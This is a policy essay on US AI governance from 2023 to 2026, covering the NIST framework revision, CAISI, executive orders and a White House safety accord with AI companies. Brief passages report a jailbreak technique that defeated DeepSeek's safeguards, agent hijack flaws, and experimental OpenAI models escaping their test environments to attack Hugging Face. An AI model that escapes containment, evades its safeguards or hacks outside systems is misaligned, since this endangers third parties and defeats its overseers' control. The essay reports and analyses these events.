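Defenders of the instruction can argue that a technical guide should not recommend whom a company hires. NIST justified the advice in 2023 by saying that people with different backgrounds share assumptions more openly and notice more risks. That is plausible, but the framework cites no evidence for it, so someone who already distrusted DEI programs would have little reason to change their mind. The staffing advice is also separate from the testing advice, and a team with similar backgrounds can still run a good bias test if it knows what to look for.

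Section 3.7 of the framework describes three kinds of bias to look for: systemic bias, which comes from institutions and society; statistical bias, which often comes from unrepresentative data; and human-cognitive bias, which comes from how people interpret information. NIST adds that all three can occur without any intent to discriminate. Trump's July order counts unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI concepts, so an official who applied that definition to the framework could strike much of the section.

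Another likely target is the executive summary's warning that AI without proper controls can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes for individuals and communities". The administration had already objected to a nearly identical line in a Biden-era research strategy. Removing this sentence and most of section 3.7 would do AI ethics real harm, because the framework would still tell companies to test for bias, in MEASURE 2.11, but would barely explain what bias is.

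The framework has less text on catastrophic-risk safety to remove. Its running text mentions catastrophic risks only once, in section 1.2.3, where NIST advises organizations to safely stop developing and using a system that poses such risks until they have the risks under control. NIST gives the same advice for systems that are already causing severe harms, so ethics advocates could cite it too. Because NIST lets each organization decide how much risk to accept, a developer could follow the framework and still carry on. An administration devoted to American dominance in AI may therefore have had less reason to object to the advice to stop.

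### The 2024 profile and the unfinished revision

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page also links the framework to a companion document, the Generative AI Profile of July 2024, which applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. The profile's list of risks includes harmful bias and access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also covers the spread of false information, so it is a more obvious place than the framework to look for references to misinformation.

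But the instruction mentions only the framework. Whoever wrote it may not have checked the text, or may have meant "AI RMF" to include the companion documents. How NIST handles the profile could reveal more about official priorities than its edits to the framework, because NIST could easily cut the profile's material on bias and leave the material on weapons.

In August 2026, more than a year after the Action Plan, the web edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) still carried a notice that repeated the instruction and described the revision as "in progress". The 2023 text remained available. NIST had planned a formal review with outside input by 2028. NIST would label a minor revision version 1.1 and a major one version 2.0, so the version number will be an early hint of how extensive the edits are.

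A critic writing for Brookings compared the instruction to top-down censorship. The comparison is partly fair, because NIST had promised an open process for updates, and the White House decided what to remove before NIST had consulted anyone in a new review. However, NIST has not yet carried out the instruction, so very little has been censored.

In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile that would extend the framework to critical infrastructure and help operators manage the risks of AI. It kept the word "trustworthy" in the title. In 2023, NIST's examples of profiles for particular uses were hiring and fair housing. Infrastructure failures are closer to the concerns of catastrophic-risk safety than to those of AI ethics, but one concept note is weak evidence that NIST prefers the former.

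### Cancelled research grants

Researchers can keep working on a subject that NIST no longer mentions, but they need funding. The administration cut hundreds of DEI-related grants across science, technology and health. That total does not separate out research on AI fairness or misinformation, so it can't show how much funding either subject lost.

Wider cuts threatened all university research. In early 2025, the administration moved to cap what the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the National Science Foundation reimburse for "indirect costs" such as laboratories, maintenance and support staff. In *Trump's budget cuts threaten AI research, top scientists warn* (Goldman, 2025), Kyunghyun Cho, a computer scientist at New York University, said AI would not be exempt. Grants from foundations and technology companies often reimburse these costs at the federal rate, so the cap could also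 reduce private support. Twenty-two state attorneys general sued, and a court temporarily stopped NIH from imposing the cap in their states.

These cuts also threatened academics working on catastrophic risks, even if a foundation paid for their research. Fairness researchers faced the added risk that officials would cancel a grant because of its subject. According to Cho, universities often pay only a small part of a researcher's salary, sometimes 5% to 10%, and grants cover the rest. A researcher who loses a grant can therefore lose their job, which doesn't usually happen when NIST deletes a line from a document.

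### How much voluntary guidance matters

The framework is voluntary, and NIST acknowledged from the start that using it would not by itself give organizations the right incentives. Companies that built their risk programs on the 2023 text can keep them, and a revised version would not prohibit anyone from testing for discrimination.

NIST's edits matter more when a law refers to the framework. Ball's example was Colorado, but the state's replacement law no longer requires risk-management programs, so the edits now matter less there. The framework could regain legal force if other states or Congress tied new duties to it, and those duties would then be based on a text without whatever NIST had removed.

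Guidance also helps employees win arguments inside their companies. An employee who wants to delay a product for a fairness audit can currently tell a skeptical manager that the federal government recommends testing for bias. If NIST deleted that advice, the employee could still cite antidiscrimination law, but would have to persuade the manager that the law applied to the product and that an audit was worth the delay. An employee who wanted more time to test a model for weapons risks would face a similar problem if NIST removed section 1.2.3, but the White House has not asked NIST to remove it.

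## How catastrophic-risk work fared under the same administration

The White House left NIST's advice on catastrophic risks unchanged, but in early 2025 senior officials spoke impatiently about AI safety. Over the next two years they kept the government's testing of dangerous models, tied it to national security and declined to make it compulsory. They also attacked Anthropic, the developer that argued most loudly for doing more.

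### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

At the February 2025 summit in Paris, Vance said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He said this did not mean dropping all safety concerns, but warned that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should check whether the rules would help the public or the company. That suspicion later became central to the case against Anthropic.

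Nobody from the US AI Safety Institute traveled with Vance, and its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left that month. Journalists then reported that NIST might dismiss up to 500 recent hires. The institute was barely a year old and had few long-serving staff, so cuts on that scale could have removed much of its workforce. NIST ended up dismissing far fewer people, and the institute kept working.

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", but the tasks he gave CAISI were close to the old institute's. It would sign voluntary testing agreements with developers and evaluate "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look for back doors in foreign models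 and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American companies.

Lutnick's list left out both discrimination and loss of human control. The word "demonstrable" also suits misuse better than loss of control. Testers can check whether a model gives working advice on a pathogen. They can look for warning signs of lost control, such as deception, but they can't demonstrate in advance that a future system will escape its operators.

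CAISI did useful work within these limits. In September 2025 OpenAI credited it with finding flaws that could have let an attacker take over a session in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. That month CAISI also published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI, which is part of NIST, also counted how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives, two months after the White House told NIST to cut "misinformation" from its main AI guidance.

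### Britain's renamed institute

Britain had made a similar change first. On February 14, 2025, three days after Vance's speech, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would study risks including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

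Kyle belonged to a Labour government that was not campaigning against "woke AI". Ministers can evidently drop bias from a safety institute's work for other reasons, such as leaving discrimination to the regulators who already handle it. Labour ministers may also have wanted to please Washington, though the timing is only consistent with that motive and doesn't prove it.

The British institute continued to study how people might lose control of advanced AI, a subject missing from Lutnick's list. Britain is therefore a clearer example than the United States of ethics being dropped from the agenda while catastrophic-risk safety stayed on it.

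### The AI Action Plan's safety provisions

The Action Plan of July 2025 went further than Lutnick had. Its drafters acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and they proposed work in several areas that catastrophic-risk researchers had long wanted governments to support:

- **Interpretability and control.** DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would run a program with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. It would study what happens inside models, how to keep them within limits, and how to make them resist attack.
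- **Evaluation.** CAISI would test frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, in partnership with their developers.
- **Biosecurity.** Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers.

The administration's AI Action Plan relieved some people who worried about catastrophic risks, because Vance's speech had given them reason to expect much less. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks advanced AI could end humanity, titled his review "America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good". Anthropic welcomed the plan's research program and its support for CAISI. The plan was also consistent with Dean Ball's hope that safety would do better once officials separated it from equity, but it isn't independent evidence for that view, because Ball had joined the White House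 and helped draft the plan.

The plan did not discuss the possibility that humans could lose control of AI. It justified interpretability research mainly because unpredictable systems are hard to rely on in defense and other work where lives are at stake. The same research might help prevent an AI from acting against its operators, but an agency could satisfy the plan by making models more dependable for soldiers.

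The plan also did not require any developer to test a model or show the results to the government, and it left out the national transparency standard for frontier developers that Anthropic wanted. Its firmest requirement concerned synthetic DNA, where the White House wanted enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". That requirement would apply to laboratories. It could make it harder to turn a chatbot's advice into a pathogen, but it would not restrict the chatbot itself.

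Funding was also unclear. The plan established that safety research was respectable in Trump's Washington, but a White House plan can't appropriate money. The administration had proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half while giving it a role in the new research program.

### "Woke" as a charge against Anthropic

The goodwill didn't extend to Anthropic. In October 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay admitting he was deeply afraid of where AI was heading. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means shaping rules so that they hurt smaller rivals. Vance had suggested the same thing in Paris without naming a company.

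Later that month Sacks accused Anthropic of an "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states such as California. In California, Anthropic had most visibly supported the 2025 law on safety frameworks and incident reports, which has no rules on discrimination. Sacks may have meant state laws on algorithmic discrimination, which he had also criticized. Either way, he used "woke" against a company whose main cause in California was catastrophic risk.

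Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a public statement that stressed the company's work for the government. He cited a study by the conservative Manhattan Institute that found an Anthropic model to be less politically biased than most big competitors' models.

During the Pentagon dispute, on February 27, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and wrote on Truth Social that the country would never let a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" dictate how its military fights. Defense Secretary Hegseth accused the company that day of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'", which made its ties to the catastrophic-risk movement part of the charge.

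But the dispute wasn't mainly about catastrophic risk. One of the two limits Anthropic wanted to keep was on mass surveillance, a civil rights issue that belongs at least as much to AI ethics as to catastrophic-risk safety. Hours after the ban, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it included similar limits. If he was right, the limits alone can't explain how harshly officials treated Anthropic.

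The split court rulings gave Anthropic a partial victory. Officials had shown other developers that a reputation for caution could become a political liability, but had not outlawed safety research or forced Anthropic to abandon it.

### Mythos and the June 2026 order

Six weeks after the ban, officials had a practical reason to work with Anthropic again. NOTUS reported that the hacking ability of the company's Claude Mythos Preview alarmed the intelligence community and that the administration's tone on safety changed within weeks. In May, CAISI reached testing agreements with three more developers, extending an arrangement that OpenAI and Anthropic had made with the old Safety Institute in 2024.

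The White House also prepared an order on frontier models. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 with technology executives present, but canceled hours beforehand. He told reporters that he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China and everyone else (Fortune, 2026). Sacks, a former czar who still advised the White House, had reportedly raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). An earlier draft asked for 90 days of early access to advanced models, while the version Trump signed on June 2 asked for about a month (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026).

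The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the leading role to security agencies. They had 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can then:

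- ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, who might include operators of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may come before the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks on July 1 and to everyone on August 1. The government could start testing on June 1, and the banks would have July to fix any flaws the model found. This order makes sense for a model like Mythos because defenders get to use it before most attackers do.

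All of this is also voluntary for developers. Trump wrote that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The order's most binding requirements apply to the government, which must strengthen its own networks, set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, and prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The order is also narrower than the Action Plan. Its tests cover cyber capabilities, and it doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons or loss of human control. Biden's order had required developers to report red-team results on all of these. CAISI can still test for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements, but the order doesn't name CAISI and gives NIST only a consulting role.

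The Center for Cybersecurity Policy described this approach as governing AI through cybersecurity, national security and procurement instead of a regulatory regime. That gives safety work a strong sponsor, because few Republicans would consider the NSA progressive. But outside researchers can't check classified tests, and a risk with no obvious connection to an enemy or a criminal may have no agency responsible for it.

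### From "hoax" to accord

In late summer 2026, loss of control became a practical problem for the companies. According to AFP in RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), OpenAI reported that experimental models had escaped their test environments, reached the internet and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a site that stores code. On September 12 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. Altman and Elon Musk then made similar appeals.

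Trump responded on September 14 with six posts on Truth Social. He called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax, accused Amodei of posing as a "perfect little angel", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) that Sacks had been making the related argument that a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" including former Biden officials was manufacturing the alarm. Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), however, described the administration as quietly split over whether to rein in AI.

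Five days later Trump put the threat to AI on a list of "Hoaxes" that he blamed on the "Radical Left". According to Earle (2026), in *Trump announces creation of 'AI Force'*, the list also included global warming, "Men in Women's Sports" and "Transgender for Everyone". Trump didn't use the word "woke" in the quoted passage, but he grouped people who feared advanced AI with supporters of transgender rights as enemies, and Ball's strategy depended on Republicans telling these groups apart.

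In the same post, Trump promised not to "in any way hinder or stifle" the industry. He said he would create an "AI Force" and look for wrongdoing through the existing criminal justice system. Meanwhile, his allies were trying to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism", according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). By September 28, however, Amodei had gone from the target of a smear campaign to a guest at a private White House dinner with Trump, according to *AI's man of the moment* (Berkowitz, 2026).

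The next day Amodei and leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking systems in unintended ways.
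2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The first layer covers more than the June order does. Monitoring alignment and preventing unintended hacking are ways to keep control of a model, so Trump had signed a document that treated part of the "hoax" as an engineering problem. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

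The weakness is that audit reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish them or send them to the government. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

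Public opinion gave Trump a reason to sign a voluntary safety pact. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), published five weeks before the midterm elections, cited a Reuters/Ipsos poll from that month. In the poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing development would be good. Trump also told reporters that he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety.

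The executive order Trump signed the same day did much less for safety. It renamed AI "super intelligence" in official usage, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as the start of a new era. Ten days earlier, he had called fears of superintelligence a hoax.

On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and including Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Its other leaders include Emil Michael, who had handled the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic. The force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), so it can't by itself make a company submit a model for testing.

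### Is "tolerated" the right word?

The administration actively supported tests of whether a model helps people hack computers or build weapons. Officials paid for such tests, negotiated access to unreleased models and gave the NSA a leading role. The administration came closer to merely tolerating research on interpretability and control, which the White House endorsed but secured little money for.

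Proposals to slow AI development or bind its developers fared worse than "tolerated" suggests. Trump revoked the one federal reporting duty, threatened state disclosure laws through his December 2025 order, and ruled out licensing under the June framework. Robles noted in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026) that Vance, at the September signing, again preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. People who think good tests and willing companies are enough could be fairly content with this, but those who think competition will push companies to cut corners lost the part of Biden's policy that mattered most to them.

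Defenders of the voluntary approach can argue that a rule protects nobody if courts suspend it. Technology groups had threatened to challenge Biden's order, according to NOTUS. Companies may also share more with officials who can't punish them for what they disclose. BGR considered the June framework a workable starting point.

But voluntary access is least reliable when a company has something to hide or a release date to meet. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Those executives already had the information that the accord's first two layers are supposed to produce.
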